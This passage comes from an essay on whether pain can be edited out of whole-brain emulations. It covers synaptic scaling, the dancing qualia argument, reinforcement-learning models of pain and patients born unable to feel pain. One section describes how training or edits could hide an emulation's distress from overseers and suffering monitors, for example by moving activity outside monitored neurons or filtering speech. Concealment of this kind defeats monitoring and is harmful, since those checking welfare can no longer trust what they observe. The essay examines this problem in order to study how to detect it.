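All these edits except the simplest input removal require information that a connectome lacks, such as exact connection strengths and the receptor densities *r*ᵢ. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest that researchers might infer the cells' functional properties from their structure, or stain the tissue with antibodies that bind to particular proteins. Stains for opioid receptors would be an obvious choice for someone planning to give an emulation painkillers. They would have to plan the staining before the scan, because the tissue can't be stained after it has been cut up and discarded.

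The missing details also include dozens of transmitters and neuromodulators, and the chains of chemical reactions they set off inside cells. The same modulator can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on their receptors. An editor who knows only the wiring could strengthen a connection to suppress pain but make it worse instead. Wiring maps can also be incomplete. Linssen and Koene cite evidence that the reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain missed some synapses, so a map may show a pain pathway as cut when a thin branch of it survives.

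Modellers can fill some of these gaps by adjusting the unknown values until the emulation behaves like the original. Linssen and Koene propose checking the result with a large battery of tests, from the timing of spikes to remembering lists of letters and copying a complicated figure. Giving the same tests to an edited copy and an unedited one could show what the edit has disturbed. But different sets of values can produce the same scores, and Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient. A model could pass every test of memory and movement with its opioid receptors in the wrong places, and the mistake might go unnoticed until someone gave it a painkiller.

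### What the network does after a cut

When neurons lose much of their input, many strengthen their remaining excitatory connections over hours or days, which brings their average firing back towards its usual level. Neuroscientists call this synaptic scaling. An emulation that copied this process would counteract the drop in firing that an editor caused by removing pain signals.

Suppose a neuron usually receives 10 units of input from the pain pathway and 2 from touch, and when the total changes, it scales all its inputs by the same factor to bring the total back to 12. Real neurons recover only partly, so this exaggerates the effect. If the editor halves the pain input, the total falls to 7, and the neuron multiplies everything by 12/7. The pain input climbs back from 5 to about 8.6, which undoes most of the edit. If the editor deletes the pain input, only the 2 units of touch remain,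 and the neuron multiplies them by six. Light touch now drives the neuron as strongly as touch and injury together did before. Whether this would hurt depends on what the rest of the brain does with the signal, but people with nerve damage often find light touch painful.

Compensation also makes an edit dangerous to undo. In the first case, the underlying pain connection has grown to about 17 units, but the editor's factor of one half masks this growth. If the editor removes the factor in one step, pain signals arrive 71% stronger than they were originally. Raising the factor slowly would give the neuron time to scale back down, much as doctors taper a patient off opioids.

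The editor could instead lower the neuron's target from 12 to 7 when halving the pain input, so that the neuron has nothing to compensate for. Switching off scaling throughout the brain is riskier, because scaling helps stop learning from driving a network into runaway activity. Adjusting single neurons also wouldn't prevent a different region from taking over the function, which Feinstein and colleagues suspect happened in Roger's brain. Compensation does not always bring pain back, since people born without working Nav1.7, a sodium channel that nociceptors need, may have unusually strong natural opioid signalling. An editor would have to run the edited emulation long enough to see whether pain returns, and if the edit fails, the emulation may suffer during the test.

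### Reading experience from activity

Monitoring an emulation for suffering requires some reason to believe that the patterns of activity that accompany suffering in people also accompany it in the emulation. The philosophers Saad and Bradley offer such a reason as part of a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent (AMP). Under AMP, developers may create an advanced digital system only if they have "access", meaning a way to know what the system experiences. They then monitor its internal states and prevent those that mark suffering.

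Access depends on whether a system is "functionally connected" to a normally functioning human. Two systems are functionally connected if a series of small replacements could turn one into the other, with each step changing no more than a tenth of the system and preserving the organisation that determines how it can behave. The laws of nature have to allow such a series, but nobody has to carry it out. The dancing qualia argument, which Saad and Bradley adapt from Chalmers, then runs as follows:

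1. A digital system *D* is functionally connected to a normally functioning human *H*.
2. *D* is also a normally functioning cognitive system.
3. If *D* had very different experiences from *H*, flipping Chalmers's switch between two neighbouring stages would cause a normally functioning system large changes in experience that it did not detect.
4. It is implausible that a normally functioning system could fail to detect such changes.
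5. So *D*'s experiences, if it has any, are probably not very different from *H*'s.

Chalmers's original paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, explains the third step with colours. If the human sees red, the silicon copy sees blue, and only ten steps separate them, at least one step must change the experience enough to notice. Chalmers keeps the steps small because replacing half a brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. For pain, *H* would be comfortable and *D* in agony, and flipping the switch would put a person in agony while they went on talking calmly.

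An emulation running on an ordinary computer has no separate chip for each neuron, so the series has to go beyond silicon replacements. Chalmers extends it by imagining that a tiny person does the work of each neuron, and that these people then take over one another's tasks until one person does everything from written records. If experience survives that, it should survive one processor computing every neuron in turn. He allows a possible exception for speed, because a circuit that runs much faster than the rest of the brain cannot replace part of it. Testers could mostly avoid this problem by slowing the emulation down.

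If the argument works, what researchers learn about suffering from people's reports and brain activity also applies to the emulation. Saad and Bradley think AMP suits whole-brain emulations because they are designed to copy the organisation of a human brain. A system trained from scratch has no such relation to a person, and AMP would forbid creating an advanced one.

AMP would also rule out some edits. Saad and Bradley point out that an emulation without its "pain center" is no longer functionally connected to a normally functioning human, so we can't use the argument to infer what it feels. Developers could shield the emulation from painful events or change how it processes them, as long as the result still corresponded to a human brain. This favours input removal over deletion.

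The two philosophers suggest ways to relax the rule. One is to accept people on drugs as the human end of the series. The case for a simulated opioid would then be well supported, because many people have taken morphine and can describe its effects. Another is to compare systems in less detail, which might allow an emulation with a dormant pain centre, though they leave open how coarse the comparison can get before the argument fails. They also consider approving one small modification at a time and using each approved system as the starting point for the next. This makes it easier to catch a change that introduces suffering, but each round weakens the comparison with a person.

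Saad and Bradley admit that AMP's strictness makes developers less likely to adopt it. AMP also forbids developers from building a system until they know it passes, so they would need a way to tell from theory rather than by testing the system. AMP currently uses only humans as its reference, and Saad and Bradley leave other animals to future research. It therefore does not yet cover the emulated rats and mice for which Sandberg proposed leaving out pain.

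Also, the argument rules out only a large difference in experience. If an emulation had a dull ache that its human counterpart lacked, the difference might be too slight to notice, but the ache could add up to a lot of suffering if the emulation ran for a very long time.

### Whether the argument holds

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, object that a change in experience need not be experienced as a change. They call the person with the original visual cortex CarboBob and the person with the silicon one SiliBob. Flipping the switch connects SiliBob in place of CarboBob. SiliBob sees blue where CarboBob saw red, but SiliBob was not seeing red a moment ago, so he may have no change to notice.

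Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, attacks the fourth step more directly. He thinks it is not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in experience if the replaced part sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain.

Both objections have some force for colours, since blue could take over red's role without disrupting anything else, but they are less convincing for agony. The silicon patient would be badly mistaken even without comparing two moments, because he would be in agony while believing himself comfortable, making plans and wanting nothing to stop. It is hard to see what would make such a state agony. Someone who thinks unpleasantness is a bare feeling, separate from any effect on thought or choice, can still accept that such a state is possible, but for that person no test of an emulation's activity will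 show whether it is suffering.

Other doubts concern the computer that runs the emulation. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects within a system, so a perfect emulation on ordinary hardware might not share the original's experiences. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) notes that the theory therefore entails a possibility that the dancing qualia argument rules out. Saad and Bradley accept that the theory and the argument conflict, and they count this against the theory. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness requires. Under such laws, no digital system would pass the first step, and AMP would permit no emulations.

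### Training, and the appearance of suffering

Bradley and Saad themselves later raised two problems for this kind of monitoring in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). They describe a fictional emulation called Emma, built from scans of thousands of people. Many of her settings start as averages, which leaves her barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she reaches something like dreaming or psychosis, and it takes about another million before she can think consistently. For much of her training, Emma is in states well outside the human range, where neuroscientists may have no idea what suffering looks like.

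This undermines the second step of the argument behind AMP, because Emma in training is not a normally functioning cognitive system. The problem is smaller for a faithful copy of one person, which starts out close to that person's brain. But Linssen and Koene mention that a low-quality emulation might develop mental disorders unknown in nature, and every edit to an emulation's pain pathways makes it less like any person whose reports could help show whether it suffers.

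The other problem is that Emma's developers have a reason to stop her from appearing to suffer, but no comparable reason to stop the suffering. Visible distress hurts sales whether or not anybody feels it. This matters even if the developers aren't cynical. In the story, a largely automated process changes Emma's settings whenever overseers object to something she does or thinks. If they object to crying, the process will try changes until the crying stops, and disconnecting her voice from her distress would work as well as relieving the distress. The same could happen with a monitor. Developers who adjusted an emulation to lower its score might succeed only by moving the activity to neurons that the monitor doesn't cover.

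### An edit that hides pain

Suppose a company emulates a woman and wants to show that she no longer suffers. Its engineers delete the connections that let pain affect her face and voice, block the movement that would pull her hand away, and filter complaints out of her speech. They do not change the circuits that make pain unpleasant. At the demonstration, her virtual hand lies on a hot plate while she looks calm and talks about the weather.

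Something close to this occasionally happens in surgery. Anaesthetists often give patients a drug that paralyses their muscles, and if the anaesthetic is too weak, a patient can be awake and in pain but unable to move or speak. Anaesthetists can check whether a patient is awake by inflating a cuff around the forearm before giving the paralysing drug, so that it doesn't reach the hand, and then asking the patient to squeeze. The emulated woman's testers also need an output that the engineers have not blocked.

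Testers could let an emulated woman walk between a blue room and a green room, and burn her hand only in the blue one. They could then make both rooms safe and see where she goes. If the burns were unpleasant, she should avoid the blue room. But avoiding it wouldn't prove that she had suffered, because flies also learn to avoid things, possibly without feeling anything, and she might stay away because she knows that burns are harmful. If she shows no preference, she may still be suffering, because the edit could have damaged her ability to learn about places, or she could have given up trying to escape. Testers can check for damaged learning by seeing whether she comes to prefer a room where she hears music she likes.

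A better test would let her relieve the sensation herself. The testers should give her a button that shuts off the damage signals for a minute, rather than one that delivers a simulated opioid, which she might press for pleasure. Someone who is not in pain would have no reason to shut off the signals. If she presses the button much more often when her hand is on the plate, and will do tedious work to keep it available, she very probably wants the sensation to stop. She could still want that because the sensation distracts her, and the test would not show whether she feels fear or grief.

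Linssen and Koene mention a more drastic form of relief, in which a suffering emulation asks its operator to end the run and destroy the backups. Such a request would be alarming, but not receiving one would be weak evidence that the suffering has gone, since most people in pain do not want to die. In this case, the speech filter might also remove the request.

The engineers cannot easily hide her internal activity. Testers can start an unedited copy from the same backup, expose both copies to the same heat, and compare the neurons that encode unpleasantness. This edit affects only what happens after those neurons fire, so the two recordings should look much alike, which would expose the company. However, testers would have to burn a copy that everyone expects to suffer. They must also know which neurons to compare, and Roger felt pain without most of the brain structures usually involved.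 Linssen and Koene observe that researchers cannot yet generally decode what a pattern of spikes means. If the edit had changed the pain circuits themselves, a difference between the recordings might reflect less suffering or the same suffering in different cells.

Finally, the testers can undo the edit and ask her whether the burn bothered her. They have to restore the connections rather than load a backup, which would erase the episode along with the edit. Her answer would be the best evidence available, because she alone could distinguish a burn she minded from one she merely noticed. But she would be answering from memory, and might fill the gaps with what she expects a hot plate to feel like. Pain that began when the connections came back could also affect her account of the episode. And if the company could still edit her, she would have a reason to tell it what it wanted to hear.

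A company determined to hide her pain could also stop her from forming new memories. Some sedatives do this to patients, who may groan during a procedure and remember nothing of it. Without new memories, she could not learn to avoid the blue room, would forget what the button did, and would have nothing to report after the engineers restored her connections. The testers would have to look for signs of pain in her internal activity, using markers that researchers had identified in people who could say when they were in pain.

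## What aversive signals teach

An edit that really removes a pain signal also removes whatever the signal did for the emulation. The size of this loss depends on which of the signal's functions the emulation still needs. When a cook burns her palm on a hot stove, aversive signals serve at least five functions.

### What happens after a burn

The cook's hand jerks back by a spinal reflex, which requires no learning. Seymour (2019), in *Pain*, groups it with other inborn reactions, such as freezing, fleeing and a change in heart rate. Circuits in the spinal cord, brainstem and hypothalamus start these reactions within a few hundred milliseconds. If an emulation has no spinal cord, the program that runs its virtual body could pull the hand away instead.

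The burn also interrupts the cook, who was planning the next course and is now thinking about her hand. To interrupt her, a signal has to reach the circuits that control attention and displace whatever they were doing. It doesn't have to hurt, since a ringing phone also interrupts, though a phone is easier to ignore. Interruption can also be harmful, for example if the kitchen is on fire and pain distracts the cook from escaping. The brain's descending connections then suppress the pain along with the inborn reactions. Seymour suggests they suppress both because the reactions start so early in the pathway that the brain may have no way to stop them without also stopping the pain.

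Seymour argues that pain is useful mainly because it teaches us to avoid future harm. A child who pulls her hand off a hot stove limits one burn, but if she learns from it, she can also avoid later ones. Learning requires a signal that changes her brain. In Pavlovian learning, something that reliably comes before pain, such as a glowing ring on the stove, begins to trigger her inborn reactions to pain in advance. In instrumental learning, she learns which actions lead to pain and which bring relief.

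The cook's palm is sore for the next few days, so she uses the other hand. To keep protecting the sore hand, she needs a signal, or a memory of one, that lasts as long as the wound. Seymour thinks lasting pain also discourages nonessential activity and makes relief a goal worth working for. Soreness makes even light contact unpleasant, so the cook learns to avoid knocks that would not have hurt a healthy hand.

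Finally, she plans. She might buy oven gloves, or decide that she would accept another burn to pull a child away from the stove. To plan, she needs to know how bad an injury would be, but she can learn that from other people. For example, most people who are careful around radioactive material have never felt its effects.

Seymour suggests that the fast reactions use crude early pain input, while planning uses the slower, processed signal that people consciously feel. He argues that conscious pain must influence at least planning, because people would avoid it if they could, even if it were only a by-product of brain activity. This argument fails as stated, since a by-product with no effects could not change anyone's choice. But people do describe their pain, reason about it and pay to get rid of it, so whatever they are describing is closely tied to planning.

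There is much less reason to think that the signal has to be felt to do its other jobs. Even some learning may not require a felt signal. An animal that receives shocks near the eye after a warning cue learns to blink at the right moment. Researchers attribute this learning to the cerebellum, and people can lose much of the cerebellum without losing consciousness.

### A lever that gives food and a burn

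The simplest models of learning from pain store one number, *V*, for how good or bad an action has turned out to be. After each attempt, the agent updates it:

*V* ← *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is the outcome, *V* is the outcome the agent expected, and *r* − *V* is the prediction error. The learning rate *a* sets how much of this error each attempt corrects.

Suppose that pressing a lever gives food worth +2 and a burn worth −10, so each press is worth −8 in total. Walking away is worth 0, and *a* is 0.5. The lever's estimated value starts at 0 and falls to −4 after one press, −6 after two and −7 after three. An agent that always picks the option with the higher estimated value stops after the first press, because 0 is better than −4.

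If an editor deletes the burn term, the outcome of a press becomes +2. The lever's value rises to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75, and the agent keeps going back even though the lever burns its hand every time. The edit has made the agent seek out an injury, because it still learns from the food but no longer from the burn. An agent with no interest in food would have learned nothing about the lever and might have left it alone, so losing pain is most dangerous when the harmful thing also offers a reward.

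The rule works whether or not the −10 is felt. If an editor could remove the feeling and keep the number, the agent would avoid the lever exactly as before. In a brain, though, the feeling and the learning signal may be hard to separate. When Corder and colleagues silenced amygdala neurons in mice, the mice seemed less bothered by heat and cold, but they also kept returning to the painful ends of their track.

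In real life, a mistake often comes several steps before the injury. Engineers call the problem of working out which step was to blame "credit assignment". Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error, solves it by letting each step learn from the one after it:

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + *a*[*r* + *V*(next) − *V*(now)]

Suppose a child walks into a kitchen, touches the stove and gets a burn worth −10. After one visit, the stove's value is −5 and the kitchen's is still 0. On the second visit, the kitchen leads to something worth −5, so its value drops to −2.5, while the stove's falls to −7.5. After the third, the kitchen is at −5 and the stove at −8.75. The warning has spread back to the kitchen, the earliest point at which the child could still turn round.

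Brain scans suggest that people learn about pain in roughly this way. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* reviews studies in which activity in several regions followed the prediction errors that such models calculate. When lasting pain got worse than expected, activity changed in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and in part of the anterior cingulate. When relief was better than expected, it changed in the amygdala and the substantia nigra. The putamen, the front of the insula and another part of the cingulate responded to both. These findings make it less likely that learning from pain depends on a single region, although the scans cannot show which of these regions cause the learning.

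If pain is a teaching signal, it should also get stronger when there is more to learn from it. Seymour expects a brief pain to hurt more when people are unsure what causes it, will meet the cause again and can do something about it. He expects lasting pain to ease while someone is working out how to relieve it, so that the pain doesn't mask the relief, and he cites experiments in which it did. If pain only measured damage, it would not change with how much there is to learn. Anyone editing an emulation to feel milder pain would therefore have to account for what it is learning at the time, as well as how badly it is injured.

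### Editing an adult

The agent that never received the −10 is like an emulated rat built without pain signals, as Sandberg proposes. The closest human case is people born unable to feel pain. But most proposals for emulating people involve scanning an adult, who has already learned to avoid hot stoves.

Take an adult emulation for which the lever is worth −8, the full value of the food and the burn together. After an editor deletes the burn term, each press gives +2. The first press raises the lever's value to −3, the second to −0.5 and the third to 0.75. At that point the lever is better than walking away, and a lifetime's caution has gone. In general, the value after *n* presses is

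*V* = 2 − 10(1 − *a*)ⁿ

so a slower learner keeps its caution for longer. With *a* = 0.1, it would take 16 presses rather than three.

However, the adult has no reason to press even once. It values pressing the lever at −8 and walking away at 0, so it walks away and never updates the −8. The old avoidance could last for as long as the emulation runs, even with no pain to reinforce it.

Real agents sometimes press the lever by accident or out of curiosity. If the emulation presses it on one visit in 20, it will need about 60 visits on average to make three presses. Anyone who tested it for only the first 20 visits would probably conclude that the edit was safe. A better test would be to make the emulation press the lever several times and then see what it chooses.

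The edited adult can also use its old fears to learn new ways of avoiding old dangers. If a new corridor leads to the old lever, the first walk along it changes the corridor's value from 0 to −4, because the lever at the end is still worth −8. Seymour notes that people also extend what they have learned about pain to similar things, so the emulation would probably be careful around an unfamiliar model of stove. The value of a danger unlike anything it met before the scan would start at 0 and stay there, or rise if the danger came with a reward.

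An adult can also reason about the edit, so the effect of telling it that burns no longer hurt depends on why it avoided them. If it cares only about pain and food, it can work out that the lever is now worth +2 without pressing it. If it cares about keeping its hand, it can work out that it should still stay away.

Editing after learning looks much safer than editing before it, but it may also do less good. The adult was already avoiding the lever and rarely got burned, so the edit prevents little pain. If the adult has never tested its old expectations, it may also go on dreading a burn that can no longer hurt it. Seymour describes how people find waiting for pain unpleasant in itself, which is why some choose to have dental work sooner. Telling the emulation about the edit might relieve its dread, but could also remove its caution.

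### Tests with simulated agents

An experimenter can run the same simulated life with and without a damage signal, much as an editor could with two copies of one emulation. In *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control a simulated body that accumulates damage over decades. The agent cannot observe the damage directly, but it receives a warning signal between 0 and 1. A strong warning reduces the agent's reward, like the −10 from the lever, and the agent can also use the warning to choose its next action. They report a 23% reduction in high-risk actions. The agents are also penalized separately for damage that has already happened, so an agent without the warning could still learn from its injuries, but only after they occurred.

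Maass (2026) asked in *Nociception as a Control Primitive* when a damage signal is worth having. In one of his simulations, each machine in a fleet chooses among eight kinds of work. One kind damages that particular machine, and there is no way to tell which until the first incident. The third incident destroys the machine. Agents with both a damage signal and a memory of what caused it lost 15% of their machines. Agents with the signal but no memory lost 53%, and those without the signal lost 55%.

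A fourth version kept the signal and the memory but attached no penalty to the signal itself. It lost 9%, not significantly different from the full version. The agents already lost income when a machine was destroyed, which was enough to make them use the signal. So in this world a damage signal works without being a punishment, provided that the agent remembers it and has some other incentive to avoid damage. But the agents had trained over many simulated lives, and they learned to avoid damage partly by losing machines.

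Maass also simulated 2,000 floor layers whose knees wear out at different rates. When they worked at full effort, they lasted until age 55.2 on average. When they felt the wear but forgot it from one allocation of work to the next, they lasted only until 56.2, because they went back to heavy work whenever the knee felt better, 6.6 times in an average career. When they felt the wear and remembered it, they never went back to heavy work and lasted until 59.6.

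Simulated workers who knew from their first day which work was gentle, and chose it, lasted even longer, until 61.5, although they produced less over their careers. This supports the idea that knowledge can replace some of what pain does, and an adult emulation would have much of that knowledge. A simulated rover gained 181 months of service from being cautious all the time and 196 months from responding to a damage signal. The signal added little because the rover's wear depended predictably on its load. Maass concludes that such a signal is worth having only if the individual cannot predict the danger, can avoid it easily and would lose a lot by ignoring it.

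Maass tested programs in worlds he built to test his theory, and his agents have nothing like emotion. The fleet result also varied between training runs. He had predicted that fewer than 15% of the machines would be lost, but only 8 of 18 runs achieved this. The gap between agents with and without the signal was large enough to remain clear despite this variation.

Aversive signals can also reduce the reward an agent collects. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025) describes simulations in which an inborn tendency to withdraw made agents learn more safely but collect less reward. Agents balanced safety and reward better when this tendency was strong only under uncertainty, an idea the researchers then tested in a behavioural task. An emulation in a very safe place might therefore do its work slightly better with weaker fear.

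### Guarding an injury

Someone recovering from an injury has to decide when to start using the limb again, usually without knowing whether it has healed. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, modelled this decision. Let *b* be the probability that the agent gives to still being injured. Demanding activity is worth +100 if the agent has healed and −400 if it has not. Resting is worth +100 if it is still injured and −100 if it has healed, because resting means going without food and other things it needs. The average values are then

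activity: 100 − 500*b*
rest: 200*b* − 100

Resting is better whenever *b* is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. With these numbers, an agent should keep protecting a limb that has probably healed, because using an injured limb does much more harm than resting a healthy one.

The agent can also test the limb, for example by putting some weight on it. Testing carries a penalty of 4 if the limb is still injured, but it gives better evidence than waiting. Starting from *b* = 0.5, the agent tests several times before it commits, which may be why people prod a sore tooth or keep bending a bad back.

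Mahajan and colleagues treat lasting pain as the belief *b*, so a stronger belief in the injury means more pain. On that assumption, an editor who fixed the pain at zero would send the agent straight back to activity, even with an unhealed injury and a loss of 400. The assumption is debatable, and they mention other ways to represent lasting pain. They chose the values by hand and have not fitted the model to data. In the model, an injury neither heals nor gets worse while the agent is deciding.

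An experiment on squid that Robyn Crook and her colleagues published in 2014 gives more direct evidence that the sensitive state after an injury is useful. Lee (2014) describes the design in *Pain's Benefit to Squid May Hold Clues to Chronic Human Pain*. The researchers cut the tip off one arm of each of 20 longfin inshore squid, a minor injury that is common in wild squid. They did the same to another 16 after numbing the arm with a local anaesthetic, which blocked the signals from the wound for about six hours. Another 20 squid received neither the injury nor the anaesthetic, and 16 received only the anaesthetic, to control for the drug's own effects.

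The researchers then put the squid in with black sea bass, which hunt by sight. According to Oceanbites' *Making the best of a bad situation*, the fish started attacking injured squid from further away, whether or not the squid had received the anaesthetic. Injured squid without anaesthetic also noticed the fish from further away and defended themselves earlier. After 30 minutes, about 75% of the uninjured squid were still alive. Lee puts survival at about 45% for injured squid that could sense the wound and under 25% for those that could not.

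The injury made squid more likely to die, and blocking the signals from it raised the risk further. But the groups were small. If every squid took part, 45% of 20 is nine survivors and under a quarter of 16 is at most three, so a few animals account for the difference. Crook's team did not claim that squid feel pain. A greater readiness to react to a predator protected the squid, and nobody knows whether any feeling came with it.

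The researchers gave the anaesthetic before the cut, so the sensitive state never developed. Permanently removing damage signals from an emulation's virtual body would likewise prevent that state after every later injury. A painkiller given after the sensitive state had begun might leave some of the extra alertness in place, but this experiment did not test that.

### Pain that no longer tracks damage

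Suppose an emulated woman hurts her back, and walking still hurts after it heals. Walking is worth +2 to her and the pain counts as −10, the same numbers as for the lever, so she learns to avoid walking just as quickly. But walking doesn't injure her, so the pain teaches her a false lesson. If an editor deletes the −10, the value of walking rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and she walks more, which is good for her, whereas the same deletion led the emulation in the lever example to injure itself.

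Chronic pain of this kind is a much better target for an edit than the pain of a fresh burn. Some chronic pain reflects continuing damage, as in an arthritic joint, and removing it could be as risky as removing any other warning. But Seymour thinks the brain often amplifies and maintains signals that began with an injury. *Learning and Unlearning of Pain* describes how learning can contribute even when no damage signals arrive from the body. If limping brings sympathy, or sitting in a certain way brings relief, these rewards can strengthen both the behaviour and the pain.

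The model of Mahajan and colleagues suggests another way pain could outlast an injury. They simulated an agent that had already healed but was unsure of it. When the penalty for testing the limb was 4, the agent tested it, found that it had healed and went back to normal. When the penalty was 16, the agent waited instead. Waiting gave such poor evidence that its belief in the injury, and therefore the pain, lasted much longer, and it more often rested when it should have been active. It was in the same position as the adult emulation that avoids a lever which no longer hurts.

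This suggests that an editor might not have to delete chronic pain. Reducing the pain of movement from 16 to 4 would be enough to make the agent test its limb again and learn that it had healed, while keeping some warning of a new injury. A brain has no single number to change, but the parabrachial neurons that become sensitive to heat after an injury look like a promising place to start.

Chronic pain may be even less closely tied to damage in an emulation than in a person. If researchers scan someone with a bad back and connect the copy to a standard virtual body, the pain may persist even though the new body has no injury. Removing input from the body would not help in that case.

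Some researchers think that chronic pain still has a use. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* reviews evidence that injured animals other than squid become more defensive. Injured caterpillars strike out at a lighter touch, and fruit flies with a damaged nerve move away from heat at a lower temperature. Lister, Maldonado Bouchard and colleagues (2019), in *Hypervigilance to Pain in the Laboratory Mouse*, trained mice to take a short route to a piece of cereal and then put fox urine on that route. Mice with chronic pain from a nerve injury were more likely than healthy mice to take a longer route instead.

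*Differential behavioral response to predator odor in neuropathic pain in mice* (Natsi, Valkanou and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that injured mice react differently to fox urine, but its results are harder to interpret as evidence of protection. In one test, with six mice in each group, injured mice spent 19% of their time near the smell and the others 13%. The researchers interpreted this as closer attention to a threat. But avoiding the smell had counted as vigilance in Lister's mice, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the idea. Injured mice also reacted for longer when the researchers sprayed plain water, and spent less time in a lit chamber. Neither this study nor Lister's used a live fox or measured survival.

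Chronic pain may help a wild mouse avoid foxes by making it anxious, but an emulated mouse in a cage with no predators gets the anxiety without the benefit. It is harder to remove false alarms while keeping true ones, since the same person can have a healed back that hurts and a hand on a hot stove. Doctors often can't tell whether a patient's tissue is still damaged, but the program that runs an emulation's virtual body stores the condition of every part it models. The program could therefore turn pain down only where the body is intact.

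## People and animals who feel no pain

A few people are born with conditions close to the edit that Sandberg proposed. They can feel a hand on their arm and tell a hot drink from a cold one, but injuries do not hurt them. Doctors call these inherited conditions congenital insensitivity to pain. These people's cases show what happens to a body without damage signals.

### A street performer and six children

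In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006), Cox, Reimann and colleagues traced one form of the condition to a single gene. Their search began with a ten-year-old boy who performed in the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals without feeling pain. He died by the age of 14 after jumping off a house roof.

His act resembles the lever that gives both food and a burn. If the crowd paid or applauded him, he got the reward without feeling the pain. Cox and colleagues treat him as an example of a child who never learned to avoid severe risks. That is plausible, but children who feel pain also jump off roofs, and nobody can say whether this boy would not have jumped if his earlier falls had hurt.

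The researchers then examined six children aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan, who had never felt pain. When a doctor squeezed their Achilles tendons, pressed a thumbnail into their fingertips or drew blood, they felt it but did not find it unpleasant. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had a broken bone or a bone infection, which went undiagnosed until somebody saw them limping or not using a limb. The children could tell hot food from cold, but two had scalded themselves when they were small, so sensing heat apparently does not make a small child pull away from hot water in time.

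The parents in each family were blood relatives, so an affected child had probably inherited the same faulty stretch of DNA from both of them. To find the gene, the researchers compared 400 genetic markers and identified one region, on chromosome 2, where every affected child had two identical copies. The best candidate among the roughly 50 genes there was *SCN9A*, which encodes the sodium channel Nav1.7. Each family had a different mutation in *SCN9A* that cut the protein short. In cultured human cells, the normal gene produced a sodium current more than 60 times as large as any of the three mutant versions.

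Three different mutations in one gene are much stronger evidence that the gene causes the condition than a single mutation, which might merely lie close to the real cause. *Loss-of-function mutations in the Nav1.7 gene underlie congenital indifference to pain* (2007) reported ten mutations in the same gene in nine families of seven nationalities. People with the condition also tend to have similar injuries. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three Bedouin sisters, aged 15, 5 and 3, who had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth, and who had repeated infections of the jawbone.

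### When sweating fails too

Mutations in the gene *NTRK1* cause another, more damaging inherited condition. They disable a receptor for nerve growth factor, a protein that developing pain neurons and the nerves controlling the sweat glands need to survive. People with the condition feel neither pain nor temperature and do not sweat, and many have an intellectual disability. *Silent Suffering*, a report on one family, estimates that the condition affects about one in 125 million births.

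*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain With Anhidrosis* attributes the repeated high temperatures of children with the condition to their inability to sweat, and their self-inflicted tongue wounds to their inability to feel pain. Overheating can cause seizures and death, so deaths from the condition do not measure how dangerous it is to live without pain.

The Pakistani children sweated normally, and their parents, teachers and doctors considered them of normal intelligence, yet they too bit their tongues, scalded themselves and walked on broken bones. Being unable to feel pain is therefore enough to cause those injuries, but it does not explain the intellectual disability. Repeated fevers may contribute to the disability, and some neurons in the brain also depend on nerve growth factor.

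A fracture that does not hurt can go unnoticed for so long that the broken ends never join (Sasnur, Sasnur and Ghaus-ul, 2011, *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*). Surgery often goes wrong too, because wounds become infected or reopen, or the fixings fail. *Silent Suffering* adds that bone needs pain fibres for its normal upkeep, so some of these fractures might heal badly even in a child who rested the limb. An emulation's virtual skeleton would need pain fibres for its upkeep only if its makers modelled that need.

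Congenital insensitivity to pain varies a good deal between patients. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes two patients with an intellectual disability and a tendency to injure themselves, and a third whose illness began later and was milder.

### Living by rules

Pérez-López, Cabrera-González and colleagues (2015), in *Update Review and Clinical Presentation in Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhidrosis*, conclude that prevention is the only treatment for the *NTRK1* condition. Parents check a child's skin, eyes and mouth for wounds, test the bathwater, and teach rules about stoves and heights. Older children learn which events ought to hurt, and some of the children in Pakistan acted as if they were in pain after football tackles. A display of pain can therefore mislead an observer as badly as a calm face can.

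The Pakistani children had injured their mouths only in their first four years, which suggests that they learned to stop biting themselves or grew out of it. They still had frequent cuts and bruises.

*A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans* (MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues, 2021) describes a man without Nav1.7 who learned as a teenager to avoid injury by noticing a tingling when heat or pressure was about to harm him. In the laboratory, the tingling grew stronger as the temperature rose above 42°C, but it never became unpleasant. The tingling warned him without hurting, but he did not learn to use it until adolescence, when he was old enough to understand why he should.

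Rules and inspections do not prevent or detect every harm. A cook who knows not to touch a hot stove can still lean on it while reading a recipe. An inspection finds a wound only after it has happened, and only if it is visible. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* describes a woman without Nav1.7 who felt no pain when she had appendicitis, which an inspection of her skin would not have revealed.

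Published cases are a poor guide to how often these routines fail. Doctors mostly meet such patients after a serious injury and write about the striking cases, so the literature omits careful adults who stay out of hospital and children who die undiagnosed.

### What else the missing channel changed

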